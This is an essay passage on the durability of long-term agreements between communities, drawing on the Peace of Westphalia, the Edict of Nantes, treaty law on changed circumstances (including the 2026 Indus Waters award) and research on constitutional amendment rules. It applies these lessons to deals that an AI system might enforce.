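In a decree of 29 September, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Choose your own religion!*, he instead called his conversion a personal matter and assured his subjects that they could keep their religion. *Court Chapels in Saxony between 1697 and 1733* (Friedrichs, 2017) recounts that the Saxon Estates, the assembly that represented the territory to its ruler, had pressed for this guarantee. They obtained further decrees in 1705 and 1717. Lutheranism remained the only public confession, Catholics could not seek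 converts, and the Privy Council took control of the Saxon church.

From Christmas 1699, Augustus held regular Catholic services in a chapel built for Lutherans at his Moritzburg hunting lodge. The Lutheran altar painting stayed there until 1746. His son also converted, so Saxony had a Catholic dynasty, but the population remained Protestant.

The treaty probably helped, though Augustus had other reasons for restraint. He needed Saxon taxes to pay for his Polish ambitions, and a rebellion at home would have been costly. The Estates evidently didn't think the treaty was enough, since they kept asking for new promises. Saxony also shows that protecting a community from its ruler's change of faith is different from protecting everyone's freedom. As Friedrichs points out, the policy looked tolerant but was nearly the opposite, because it kept Catholics out of sight.

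The Protestants had protected their land against a ruler's conversion, but Augustus's conversion showed that they had no clear way to replace a representative who no longer shared their religion. The elector of Saxony directed the Protestant body in the Diet, and Augustus refused to give up the position. A relative from another branch of the family took over the work but still needed approval from Dresden, Augustus's capital, for every decision. Over the following decades, influence passed to Hanover and Brandenburg. A community with an AI delegate should decide in advance who can replace the delegate and on what grounds.

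### Equal offices in a changing city

Augsburg had both Catholic and Protestant citizens, so from 1648 the two groups shared municipal offices equally, whatever their numbers. Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Augsburg, Imperial City* gives population figures that show how the effect of this equal split changed.

| Year | Protestants | Catholics | Group with more office-holders per head |
|---|---|---|---|
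| 1635 | 12,017 | 4,415 | Catholics, by a factor of 2.7 |
| 1809 | 11,534 | 16,944 | Protestants, by a factor of 1.5 |

The second count came three years after Bavaria had absorbed the city and the old system had ended, but Protestants had already become the minority in the first half of the eighteenth century. The fixed split protected Catholics first and Protestants later. Modern power-sharing ratios can work in the same way, but in Augsburg each side was the minority long enough to benefit from the rule. This makes Augsburg stronger evidence that equal shares work as insurance than a case in which the same group always gains.

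The arrangement didn't end arguments about what the treaty meant. *Misunderstandings and Appalling Disunity* (Gray, 2017) describes people at several levels of society interpreting the treaty to their own advantage in an explosive dispute over rebuilding a Lutheran church. The city government also divided its records. According to the Augsburg City Archives, Protestants set up a separate administrative archive in 1712 and Catholics followed in 1757.

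Catholics and Protestants also kept apart in private life. Historisches Lexikon Bayerns uses the historian Étienne François's phrase "invisible border" for this division, which showed in first names, dress, marriages and the fronts of houses. *Lutheran Conversion and Confessional Contact in Augsburg* (2025) reports that neighbours mixed peacefully in markets and taverns but seldom changed religion. After 1648, a conversion could threaten the political order as well as upset a family.

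Fear of forced conversion had been hardening the boundary between Catholics and Protestants since 1555, and the war can only have made it worse. Equal office-holding probably gave people another reason to keep the groups distinct, because nobody can divide posts between two religions without knowing who belongs to which. RETOPEA's *Michel de Montaigne on confessional parity* recounts that Montaigne, a French writer who visited in 1580, found marriages between Catholics and Protestants taking place "daily". His account is weak evidence that equal office-holding caused the later separation, because he was a traveller reporting an impression and the city council already had equal numbers of each religion when he visited.

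### A promise that one side could withdraw

In 1598, after decades of civil war, King Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes. Henry was a former Protestant who had converted to Catholicism to secure the throne. The edict gave French Protestants, known as Huguenots, the right to worship in specified places, access to public office and special courts to hear their disputes. Separate royal grants let them keep garrisons in fortified towns for a limited period, which Henry and his successor extended.

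Henry IV called the Edict of Nantes perpetual and irrevocable, but it was a royal law, and the Huguenots had no way to stop a later king from repealing it. Their fortified towns were their closest thing to an enforcement mechanism. Louis XIII took away the Huguenots' military privileges in 1629 after defeating them in war. They kept the right to worship, but it now depended on the king's goodwill.

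His son, Louis XIV, restricted their worship and the jobs they could hold, then sent soldiers to live in Protestant homes until the families converted. In October 1685 he revoked the edict, saying that most Huguenots had become Catholics and no longer needed it. He ordered Protestant ministers to leave within two weeks and forbade other Huguenots to go, but perhaps 200,000 escaped.

Louis had used force to reduce the number of Protestants, then cited the reduction as an excuse to end their protection. Any term that depends on a community's size could encourage the same abuse. If the Builders could cancel the Gardeners' guaranteed 360 units once there were fewer than 100 Gardeners, they would have a reason to drive Gardeners out. A guaranteed minimum should hold however small the protected community becomes, at least when the other side could have caused the decline.

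The word "perpetual" appeared in both the French edict and the Osnabrück treaty, so it can't explain why one lasted longer. German Protestants had princes with their own lands, votes and soldiers, and Sweden and France were outside guarantors of the treaty. An emperor who tried to repeal it would have faced opposition from all of them. The Huguenots were a minority in one kingdom, and by 1685 they had no comparable protection. The two countries differed in too many other ways for this to be a clean test, but the comparison suggests that control over repeal matters more than a promise never to repeal.

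### Why the German settlement lasted, and who paid

The Westphalian settlement remained part of the Empire's constitution until the Empire collapsed under pressure from Napoleon in 1806. Wyduckl emphasises in *The Imperial Constitution and Imperial Doctrine of Public Law* that the settlement was both a treaty and a fundamental law, binding the emperor as well as the territorial rulers. The settlement gave people who still disagreed about religion a written text to argue from, and it replaced majority votes on religion with consent.

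The treaty also required every party to help enforce it by aiding the injured side if three years of peaceful attempts failed to settle a violation. The delay gave the parties time to calm down, but a small community could wait years for help that might never come.

Duhamelle's review of Fuchs attributes the settlement's survival to the reference date's informal role as a pledge of trust and a shared starting point for negotiation. The date came to serve this role even where officials ignored it, and its authority grew during the eighteenth century. This counts against the idea that a deal lasts because someone enforces it exactly. An AI system that insisted on the position of 1 January 1624 in all 119 disputed cases might have restarted the war. Brandenburg and Palatinate-Neuburg did nearly fight again in 1651, when they clashed over the territories they had divided between them.

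Local flexibility seems to have worked because the main limits stayed firm. Officials could accept a different date for one duchy without reopening the question of whether Protestants should exist in the Empire. The Gardeners and the Builders could copy this by giving their enforcer strict instructions about the guaranteed minimum and letting local members settle smaller disputes by agreement, even if the result departs from the text.

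The settlement lasted, but it was not always just. A Lutheran born in 1724 could have fewer rights than her cousin in the next valley because of how people there had worshipped a century earlier. The emperor excluded most of his own Austrian and Bohemian lands from the protections for Protestant worship. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg ordered the expulsion of Protestants from his territory, and about 20,000 left. The right to leave was better than imprisonment or death, but exile is a severe hardship to suffer for keeping a belief. Whether a right to leave can justify binding people is a separate question.

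The treaty also required magistrates to forbid anyone to attack or cast doubt on it, in public or in private. The negotiators understandably wanted this after thirty years of war, but the ban made it harder for later generations to explain what was wrong with the terms, including to rulers who might have agreed to change them. A community's AI enforcer should never have a duty to suppress arguments against the deal it enforces.

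People outside the three recognised confessions fared worst. The negotiators admitted Calvinists, who by then had the support of powerful princes, and stated that no other religion would be accepted or tolerated. This excluded Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism and had no such support. Some rulers tolerated Anabaptists and other minorities locally, but the settlement gave these groups no right to toleration.

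The German settlement left out Calvinists, who waited 93 years for a place in it and got one at the end of a war. The Gardeners and the Builders could make the same mistake by dividing all 1,000 units between themselves. A third community might form twenty years later, perhaps from members who had left both. If the signatories held back 50 units for such groups, each contributing in proportion to its original share, the Gardeners would give up 30 and the Builders 20.

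## Release from a deal when circumstances or parties change: treaty law

After sixty years, the Builders might argue that circumstances have changed so much since their predecessors signed the deal that it should end. States have made this argument about treaties for centuries, and international law has rules for judging it. Treaties are a useful comparison because they are the best-tested promises between bodies that outlive everyone who made the promise. A deal between two communities would not itself be a treaty, since only states and international organisations can make treaties.

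The argument is traditionally called *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus", meaning that an agreement binds only while the conditions behind it last. The opposing principle is *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a general set of rules that states adopted in 1969, makes keeping agreements the default and sets out the exception in Article 62.

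### The conditions in Article 62

Article 62 prohibits a state from using a change of circumstances to leave a treaty unless it meets every condition in the article.

A change justifies release only if it is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The second condition is hard to meet for a community whose values have drifted, because anyone at the signing can predict that the Builders will want something different in sixty years, even if nobody can say what. Better forecasting at the start also weakens any later request for release, since members can hardly call a change in membership unforeseen if the delegates had membership forecasts when they bargained.

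The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the consent of the parties, not just one of them. Suppose the Builders signed mainly because their founder was ill and wanted peace before she died, but the Gardeners' consent had nothing to do with her health. Her recovery would then release neither group.

Last, the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Suppose the Builders promised to pump water to the Gardeners' forests, at a cost of 2 units a year. They have a plausible case for release if the river shifts and pumping now costs 40 units, but no case if it still costs 2 units and they have stopped caring about forests, because what they have to do is still exactly what they promised.

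The case for release from the 600–400 split is weak under these tests. Neither side knew which community would grow, and that uncertainty was a reason to sign. The Builders' main duty is to leave the Gardeners' 600 units alone, which is no harder for 550 Builders than it was for 400. Article 62 covers only changes after signing, so it differs from Forethought's proposal to void misjudged deals.

Two exceptions narrow the article further. Under one, a state can't use the article to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, since reopening borders could start wars. The treaty text published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, records that Afghanistan and Morocco did not think this exception protected unequal treaties or ones contrary to self-determination. Argentina, by contrast, rejected any release for unforeseen change. If the 1,000 units were land, the deal between the Gardeners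 and the Builders would look a lot like a boundary treaty.

A state also can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach, either of the treaty or of another international obligation it owes to a party. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, considered a broader proposal from Pakistan for a provision about any party that had "substantially contributed to the change" (*834th Meeting*, 1966). If the Builders became the majority by recruiting Gardeners, and had never promised not to, the final wording wouldn't stop them from relying on the change, but a bar on any party that had helped to cause it would.

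Even a state with a good case for ending a treaty has to notify the other party, normally wait at least three months and, if the other party objects, seek a peaceful settlement. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains the worry behind such safeguards in its commentary on breach. Some jurists feared that a state would allege a trivial or invented violation to leave a treaty it now found embarrassing. The commission kept a separate ground for cases where performance had become impossible, and gave the physical examples of an island sinking, a river drying up and a dam being destroyed.

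### Iceland's fishing limits

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, first applied these conditions in *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973). In 1961, Britain had accepted a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland. In return, Iceland agreed that either country could ask the court to settle a dispute over any further extension. Iceland later announced a 50-mile zone that would take effect in September 1972, and Britain sued.

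Iceland refused to appear, but it had argued in letters that circumstances had changed because foreign fleets were exploiting the surrounding seas ever more heavily. The court accepted that Article 62 largely reflected customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention, and that a threat to a country's vital interests could be a fundamental change. But Iceland was trying to escape its duty to let the court hear the dispute, and the court found that more intensive fishing had not made this duty any heavier. To justify release, the change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The 1961 agreement had anticipated this kind of dispute over a wider fishing zone.

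The judgment protects dispute clauses in particular, because changes in forests or populations rarely turn a promise to let an arbitrator decide into a different promise. Iceland still got most of what it wanted. It extended its zone to 200 miles in 1975, its patrol boats clashed with British ships, and the British trawlers had left by the end of 1976.

### Hungary's dam after communism

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) is closer to a case of value drift. In 1977, the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a linked system of dams on the Danube. Opposition to the project became part of the wider movement against Hungary's government. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, abandoned it that October, and in May 1992 gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. Czechoslovakia had already started work on a substitute scheme, and in October 1992 it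 diverted most of the river onto its own territory.

Hungary argued that almost everything behind the treaty had changed. The two countries had meant it to serve socialist integration, and both had since turned to market economies. The project looked less profitable, and people knew and cared more about environmental damage.

The ICJ agreed that politics had been relevant in 1977. But the treaty was for producing energy, controlling floods and improving navigation, and none of those aims depended on communism, so the political conditions were not an essential basis of the parties' consent. The court said the same about the economic system. It didn't regard new environmental knowledge as completely unforeseen, because the treaty already contained articles that let the parties adapt to it. Even together, the changes would not radically transform the parties' remaining obligations.

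The treaty stayed in force, although both sides had broken it. The court held that Hungary had no right to abandon the works and that Czechoslovakia had no right to operate its substitute for them. It told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate.

The reasoning depends on how the court described the treaty's purpose, since a dam produces electricity under any ideology. A deal between value communities is harder to separate from its members' beliefs, because the Gardeners want their 600 units only as a means to wild land. A later Gardener could fairly say that valuing wild land was the basis of her community's consent. She would still have to show that it was also a basis of the Builders' consent, and that the change had transformed her obligations. The court's point about adaptation also creates a problem for drafters, because any clause that lets later members adjust the terms makes it harder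 for them to claim that they need to leave.

The ICJ has never released a state from a treaty under Article 62. The best-known success came in the European Court of Justice, in *Racke* (1998). The European Community had suspended a trade agreement with Yugoslavia in 1991 as the country collapsed into war, which raised duties for a German company that imported wine from Kosovo. The court upheld the suspension because the agreement had depended on peace and on institutions able to carry it out. It asked only whether the Community had made an obvious mistake, which is an easier test for a state to pass than the ICJ's.

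### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan now disagree about the same rule. When Britain partitioned India in 1947, the new border cut across the rivers of the Indus basin. After nine years of talks brokered by the World Bank, the two countries signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960. According to Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026), India got the three eastern rivers, with about 33 million acre-feet a year, and Pakistan got the three western rivers, with about 135 million. India may use the western rivers only in limited ways, such as for hydroelectric plants that store little water. The treaty has no end date, and the two governments can change or end it only by making another treaty.

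This is a fixed share in the sense used earlier, and it survived wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. Völkerrechtsblog's *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith*, which is sympathetic to India, dates India's requests to revise the treaty to at least 2001 and describes a more systematic effort from 2023. Pakistan had little reason to hurry, since it already held about 80 percent of the water.

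On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) points out that the word "abeyance" appears nowhere in the treaty.

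India gave broader reasons in its formal letter of 24 April, reproduced in Pakistan's submission to the arbitrators (Pakistan, 2025). It cited "significantly altered population demographics", the need for clean energy and other changes in the assumptions behind the division of the water. It also accused Pakistan of terrorism and of refusing to renegotiate.

The population argument is weaker than it sounds, because India's population has more than tripled since 1960 but Pakistan's has grown more than fivefold. If the treaty had indexed water to national population, Pakistan's share would have grown. The number of people living in each country's part of the basin would be a better measure, but the letter gives no figures. A party that wants to leave a deal will naturally mention the increase in its own needs and omit the increase in the other side's.

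### The award of 31 August 2026

Pakistan had begun arbitration in 2016 over two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. In 2022, the World Bank appointed the chairman of a Court of Arbitration and a neutral expert to examine technical questions. India objected to the two proceedings running at once and boycotted the court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) reports the court's first response to the abeyance, a ruling that it could still hear the case. The court then held a three-day hearing on the treaty's status, which ended on 28 April 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026).

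On 31 August, the five arbitrators unanimously held that the treaty remained fully in force. India had made no submissions, so they looked for its reasons in official letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) describes how they dealt with each possible ground.

| Possible ground | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| India's sovereignty | No rule lets a state leave a treaty on this basis |
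| Pakistan's refusal to renegotiate | The treaty doesn't require talks on amendment, and Pakistan had shown some willingness |
| Pakistan's objections to Indian dams | The treaty gives Pakistan a procedure for objecting |
| Cross-border terrorism as a breach | Even if proved, it would not breach a treaty about water |
| Changes in population, energy needs, dam technology, terrorism and climate | Foreseeable in 1960, not central to consent, or no radical effect on India's obligations |
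| Armed conflict | None existed at the time, and the treaty would continue through one |
| A countermeasure against Pakistan's alleged wrongdoing | India had not met the conditions |

India has never joined the Vienna Convention, and Pakistan signed it without ratifying it, so the rule on changed circumstances could apply to them only as customary law. Bar and Bench's *Unilateral Abeyance* called that rule the only ground India could rely on.

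Population growth seems to fail all three tests. It was foreseeable in 1960, and nothing suggests that both governments signed on the understanding that it would stop. India's main duty on the western rivers is to let the water flow, which is no harder to do when India has more people. Leaving water in a river is a greater sacrifice when more people could use it, so this reasoning is a little harsh. But the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* test depends on how much the state now has to do, and going without something it would like doesn't obviously qualify. Later Builders who wanted more than 400 units would have the same problem.

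The court also barred India from pouring concrete at Ratle for the power intake, or for the dam wall above a certain level, until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. ThePrint expects that ruling in July 2027. The court reasoned that the structures would be extremely difficult to remove once India had built them in reinforced concrete. A community waiting for a ruling on whether it may build on old forest should face a similar ban.

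India rejected the award the same day. It said it had never recognised the panel and would not be bound by it, according to News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026). Pakistan cited the award in a letter to the UN Security Council, and India dismissed the letter on 22 September, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). The two countries argued again at an informal Security Council meeting in November. Global Rift reports that India's foreign ministry said on 20 November that there was "absolutely no change" in its position.

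So far, India's lack of reservoirs has protected Pakistan's supply more than the award has. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of the western rivers until it builds reservoirs. India has stopped sharing flood and flow data, which endangers people downstream. It has also invited bids for a tunnel that would divert about 1.9 million acre-feet a year from the Chenab, one of Pakistan's rivers. That is about 1.4 percent of Pakistan's allocation, but further projects could divert more. Pakistani officials have told DW and others that they would treat the loss of their water as an act of war.

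The award may still affect what other governments are willing to support. Naho Mirumachi, a professor of environmental politics, told Business Standard that it carries diplomatic weight. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, told DW that abeyance gives India leverage over Pakistan's behaviour. That leverage works only if India can offer to resume the treaty, so both governments may have reasons to preserve the 1960 text.

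Iceland and India show that a state can lose the legal argument and carry on anyway. Defiance has real drawbacks, but it gives states a way out of terms they find intolerable, which probably makes such a narrow legal rule easier to accept. An AI enforcer that nobody could resist would remove that way out. If the Gardeners and the Builders copied Article 62 into their deal and had such an enforcer apply it, they would bind their successors more tightly than international law binds states in practice.

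### When the party itself changes

Later members might instead argue that, although the circumstances are much the same, they are not the party that signed. Under international law, however, a state is distinct from its government and its people, so a state that changes its government, constitution or official ideology is still the same state and remains bound by its treaties.

Iran's 1979 revolution changed the country's religious and political aims as well as its rulers, but it did not end the treaty of amity that the Shah's government had signed with the United States in 1955. In 1980, when revolutionaries were holding American diplomats hostage, the ICJ ruled that the treaty was still part of the law between the two countries. Iran later relied on it too, suing the United States over attacks on Iranian oil platforms and over sanctions. The Soviet government, by contrast, repudiated the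 tsars' foreign debts in 1918. Creditors never accepted this, and in the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle old claims.

Different rules apply when one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, which lawyers call state succession. The 1969 convention doesn't cover this. The International Law Commission's *Reports of the Commission to the General Assembly* (1966) explains that succession belonged to a separate project, and that the commission didn't think it could write useful rules on what happens to a treaty when a party ceases to exist. The separate project became the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties, which states adopted in 1978. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent for a community.

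| What changes | What happens to its treaties | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A state's government or constitution | They continue | The Builders get new leaders, or members with new views |
| A colony becomes independent | It starts without them and may choose to join | A group escapes a deal that outsiders signed for it |
| A state splits | They normally continue for each part | The Builders divide into two wings |
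| Two states unite | They normally continue for the territory they covered | The Builders absorb another community |
| Any of these, where a treaty set a boundary | The boundary stays | The division of land stays |

The first row comes from the general law on states, and the rest come from the 1978 convention. Fewer than thirty states have joined that convention, and lawyers dispute how far some of its rules bind states that haven't, especially the rule about states that split.

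The clean slate for former colonies is the closest treaty law comes to accepting the dead-hand objection. A colony's people had no say in treaties that a foreign power made for them, so at independence they may choose whether to keep those treaties. A Builder born after the signing could claim to be in the same position. But under the convention, the clean slate depends on who made the treaty, and the people who signed for the Builders were Builders. Descendants of a self-governing people get no clean slate, however little they resemble their ancestors. The later Builder's claim would be much stronger if the first Builders had signed on behalf of a smaller group that never accepted their authority.

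When Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, became independent in 1961, it offered to keep applying Britain's bilateral treaties for two years while it reviewed them. After that, any it hadn't agreed to keep would generally lapse. A group that broke away from the Builders could make a similar offer for the Builders' deals, which would give its neighbours time to prepare.

The clean slate rule does not apply to boundaries. Colonial powers drew many African borders without consulting the people who lived there, but in 1964 African governments pledged to respect the borders they had inherited because they feared that reopening one would reopen them all. The 1978 convention also protects some other arrangements attached to land. The ICJ applied this rule in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* and held that Slovakia had inherited the dam treaty from Czechoslovakia, even though Slovakia did not exist as a state when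 the treaty was signed in 1977.

After a split, it can also be unclear which part, if any, is the original party. When the Soviet Union broke up, other states accepted Russia as its continuation, and Russia kept its seat on the Security Council. When Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue Yugoslavia in 1992, the UN refused to accept this. Both decisions depended heavily on what other states would agree to. If two groups each claimed to be the real Gardeners, an enforcer would need a rule for choosing between them or dividing the 600 units. Without such a rule, the Builders would have a reason to recognise whichever group asked for less.

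### Whether a change of values has ever counted

No international court appears to have released a state from a treaty because its own people came to want something different. Hungary came closest to asking for this, and it lost. The changed circumstances in *Racke* were a war and the collapse of a state's institutions. Governments have sometimes got out of treaties by political means. Bar and Bench lists China's termination of an 1865 treaty with Belgium among the precedents for changed circumstances. The treaty gave Belgians special legal privileges in China, which a more nationalist China would no longer tolerate. Belgium sued in 1926, but the two countries agreed on a new treaty before the court could decide. The case therefore shows only that a determined government can force a renegotiation.

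A change of values can end a treaty when nearly everyone shares it. Under Article 64 of the 1969 convention, a treaty becomes void if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm, a rule so widely accepted that states recognise no exceptions to it. The prohibition of slavery is one such norm. In 1762, the Dutch colonial authorities in Suriname made a treaty with the Saramaka, a community founded by people who had escaped from slavery. It required the Saramaka to hand over later escapees. In *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that even if this agreement had been a valid international treaty, it would now be void. The court made this remark in a judgment about compensation, but no court has come closer to granting the release that later members would want.

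That route is of little use to the Builders or the Gardeners, because their disagreement can't produce a rule that both accept without exception. Hungary had the same difficulty in 1997, when neither side claimed that environmental protection had become a peremptory norm.

Changed values have had more effect on how states must carry out a treaty than on whether they are released from it. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the ICJ refused to release Hungary but told both countries to apply modern environmental standards to a project they had designed in the 1970s. An enforcer might similarly let later Gardeners perform an old duty by a method they could accept, but only if it were free to interpret the terms by later standards. An enforcer that always read the terms as the founders did would have kept ordering the Saramaka to return people to slavery.

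## Amendment rules and unamendable clauses

If an enforcer reads the terms as the founders did, later members can change what they owe only by amending the terms. The signatories can decide how hard the terms will be to amend. They can raise the share of votes needed, require a second vote after a waiting period, give each community a veto, let the terms expire, or forbid some changes. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called entrenchment.

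### How long each rule keeps a deal alive

Suppose 30 percent of all Gardeners and Builders oppose the deal at signing, opposition grows by one percentage point a year, and opponents call a vote as soon as they can win it.

| Rule for ending the deal | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Just after year 20 |
| Simple majority, twice, five years apart | Just after year 25 |
| Two-thirds | Year 37 |
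| Three-quarters | Year 45 |
| Unanimity | Year 70 |
| Expires every 25 years unless a majority renews it | Year 25 |
| Ban on ending it | Never, by a vote |

Under the two-thirds rule, most members want to end the deal about 17 years before they can. If opposition grew by only half a percentage point a year, it would reach a simple majority after 40 years and two-thirds after 73, a gap of 33 years. If opposition levelled off at 60 percent, the two-thirds rule would have the same effect as a ban on ending the deal. The signatories can't forecast how opposition will change well enough to know which of these outcomes they are choosing.

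Requiring a second vote also protects a deal against panic, and it delays a lasting majority less than a two-thirds rule does. Suppose a drought pushes opposition from 40 to 55 percent in year 10, and opposition soon returns to its rising trend. A simple majority would end the deal that year. If a second vote were required in year 15, opposition would be 45 percent by then and the deal would survive. A two-thirds rule would also save the deal, but it would later delay a lasting majority by 17 years instead of five.

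If each community has a veto over ending the deal, the outcome depends on how many opponents each community has. If the Gardeners' membership falls steadily from 600 to 450 over sixty years, each community has 500 members in year 40, when 700 people oppose the deal. If 480 of those opponents are Builders and 220 are Gardeners, a two-thirds vote of everyone would end the deal. A rule requiring a majority in each community would keep it, because only 220 of the 500 Gardeners oppose it.

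An expiry date shifts the burden of winning a vote from a deal's opponents to its supporters. If 55 percent of members oppose the deal in year 25, they can't repeal it when repeal requires two-thirds, but they can block its renewal when renewal requires a majority.

### What harder rules have done to constitutions

National constitutions provide most of the evidence on amendment rules. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) examines every amendment in the 50 American states since 1776 and compares the patterns with those in 32 national constitutions. Lutz scored the difficulty of each procedure by its steps and found that harder procedures made amendments rarer. Longer constitutions were amended more often because they give people more to amend.

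The scores don't predict well how often an individual country amends its constitution. Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applies Lutz's method to 106 democracies and gives the United States 5.10, Switzerland 4.75 and Japan 3.10. Yet Switzerland amends its constitution often, while Japan has never amended the one that took effect in 1947.

Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, argue that amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes to whether amendment is desirable, matters more than formal rules. They measure it by how often a country amended its previous constitution. Across 790 constitutions, this measure predicted the amendment rate better than the formal procedure did, and none of their measures of the procedure was statistically significant.

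Their measure of culture, the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution, has two problems. A country that replaces its constitution may keep the same amendment procedure, so the old rate may partly reflect that procedure. The measure can also rest on very little evidence. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend* points out that the measure for the United States depends on the Articles of Confederation, which Americans never amended before replacing them.

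Tsebelis (2025) argues in *Changing the Rules* that formal rules do matter. Tsebelis scored 103 democracies by how many bodies must approve an amendment and how large a majority each needs, then asked country experts which amendments were important. Hard procedures reliably made amendments rare, but easy ones only allowed them, so some countries with easy procedures amended often and others hardly at all. Testing only for a straight-line relationship can miss this pattern.

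The average difference was still large. On Tsebelis's fitted line, a country with a fairly easy procedure (0.5 on the index) passes amendments in about 37 years in a hundred, and one with a hard procedure (1.5) in about seven. For amendments that transformed part of the constitution, the figures are about six years and less than one. The exact effect of any threshold remains uncertain, however, because other researchers' indexes rank countries quite differently. Tsebelis's scores have a correlation of 0.78 with one of them and only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's.

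This pattern favours a fairly low threshold for the Gardeners and the Builders. Members who remain content probably won't make many amendments, whereas a very high threshold will block change even when most members want it. Habit can also provide stability without a formal barrier. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) gives the example of Britain, where politicians restrain themselves in constitutional matters although they have no special amendment procedure. But a community can't rely on restraint for sixty years, because newcomers may not share its older members' habits.

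Procedures can also work differently than their designers intended. In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with a general election between them, and revisions must be at least five years apart. The election was supposed to give voters a say on the amendment, but according to Contiades and Fotiadou, Greeks normally vote on other issues, and distrust between parties is the main obstacle to amendment. If the Gardeners want their members to reconsider a proposal during a waiting period, they should hold a separate vote on it.

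Difficult amendment procedures may also shorten a constitution's life. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, the term Jefferson proposed. That figure includes the constitutions of dictatorships and those that lasted only months. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, the legal scholar Richard Albert gives an average of 43 years for democracies.

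Elkins and colleagues argued in a 2007 paper that wars, crises and ambitious leaders all threaten constitutions. They found that three design features help a constitution survive: a flexible amendment procedure, the inclusion of many groups in adopting it, and specific wording. When circumstances change, people can amend a flexible constitution, but they may find it easier to replace a rigid one. The United States Constitution is an exception, since it is both very old and very hard to amend.

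This evidence comes from countries where people could discard the whole document. If an AI system enforced the deal and nobody could overrule it, rigidity would no longer shorten the deal's life. The deal could last for centuries while most members hated it, so its survival would be much weaker evidence that they accepted it.

### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

A two-thirds rule gives little protection if a simple majority can abolish it. Until 2000, certain taxes and bonds for schools in California needed approval from two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 percent voted to lower it to 55 percent.

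Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this example to explain self-stability. Suppose a group of *n* members needs *s* votes to approve any change, including a change to *s* itself. The rule is self-stable if, for every alternative *s′*,

number of members who prefer *s′* to *s* < *s*

so no alternative could win under the existing rule. Members choose between rules before they know what proposals will come up. Each has some probability of favouring change, and prefers the rule most likely to produce the outcome they will want.

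A hypothetical ten-member land council has six eager members, who each have a 99 percent chance of supporting any proposal, and four cautious members, who each have a 1 percent chance. An eager member likes a four-vote rule best, because if only three people support a proposal, she is slightly more likely than not to be outside that group, but if four do, she is probably one of them. The cautious members like an eight-vote rule best.

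Only the seven-vote and eight-vote rules are self-stable here, since neither group can change them alone. An ordinary majority of six isn't self-stable, because the six eager members would use it to lower the requirement to four votes, and the four cautious members would then have enough votes to raise it again.

If all members are equally likely to favour change, an ordinary majority rule is self-stable, even in a group that dislikes nearly every proposal. Each member expects to be in the majority more often than not, so nobody gains by letting the minority win. If some members are likelier to favour change than others, there may be no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five members, in which three would vote to lower the number of votes required from three to two, and the other two would then use their two votes to raise it back to three.

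A separate rule for changing the voting rule can prevent this. Majority voting on ordinary questions, with unanimity required to change the voting rule, is self-stable in every group. The more familiar combination, which requires only two-thirds for amendments, can fail. In a group of 16 with eleven eager members and five cautious ones, the eleven have just over two-thirds of the votes and would lower the threshold for ordinary decisions to six votes.

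Requiring unanimity makes a voting rule stable, but it has a serious drawback, because one stubborn member could preserve a bad rule forever. The model also assumes a fixed population. The council's seven-vote rule would stop being self-stable if an eager newcomer replaced one of the cautious members, because seven eager members could then lower the requirement. Turnover can therefore undermine a voting rule as well as the deal it protects.

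Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that give every member an equal vote. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction. Suppose members are equally likely to support or oppose each future proposal, independently of one another, and someone who expects to do equally well under two rules might vote for either. Then, among all rules under which unanimous votes prevail and extra support never defeats a proposal, only dictatorship is certain to survive a vote on itself.

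Two rule changes can be enough to let one member decide everything. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal decide by majority, and someone proposes letting either Ada or Ben approve anything alone. When only Ada wants something, the new rule helps Ada and hurts Ben, and when only Ben wants something, it does the reverse. These cases are equally likely, so neither expects to gain or lose overall, and both might vote for it. Cal expects to lose but has only one vote. Once the new rule passes, Ada can use it to approve another rule that lets Ada decide everything.

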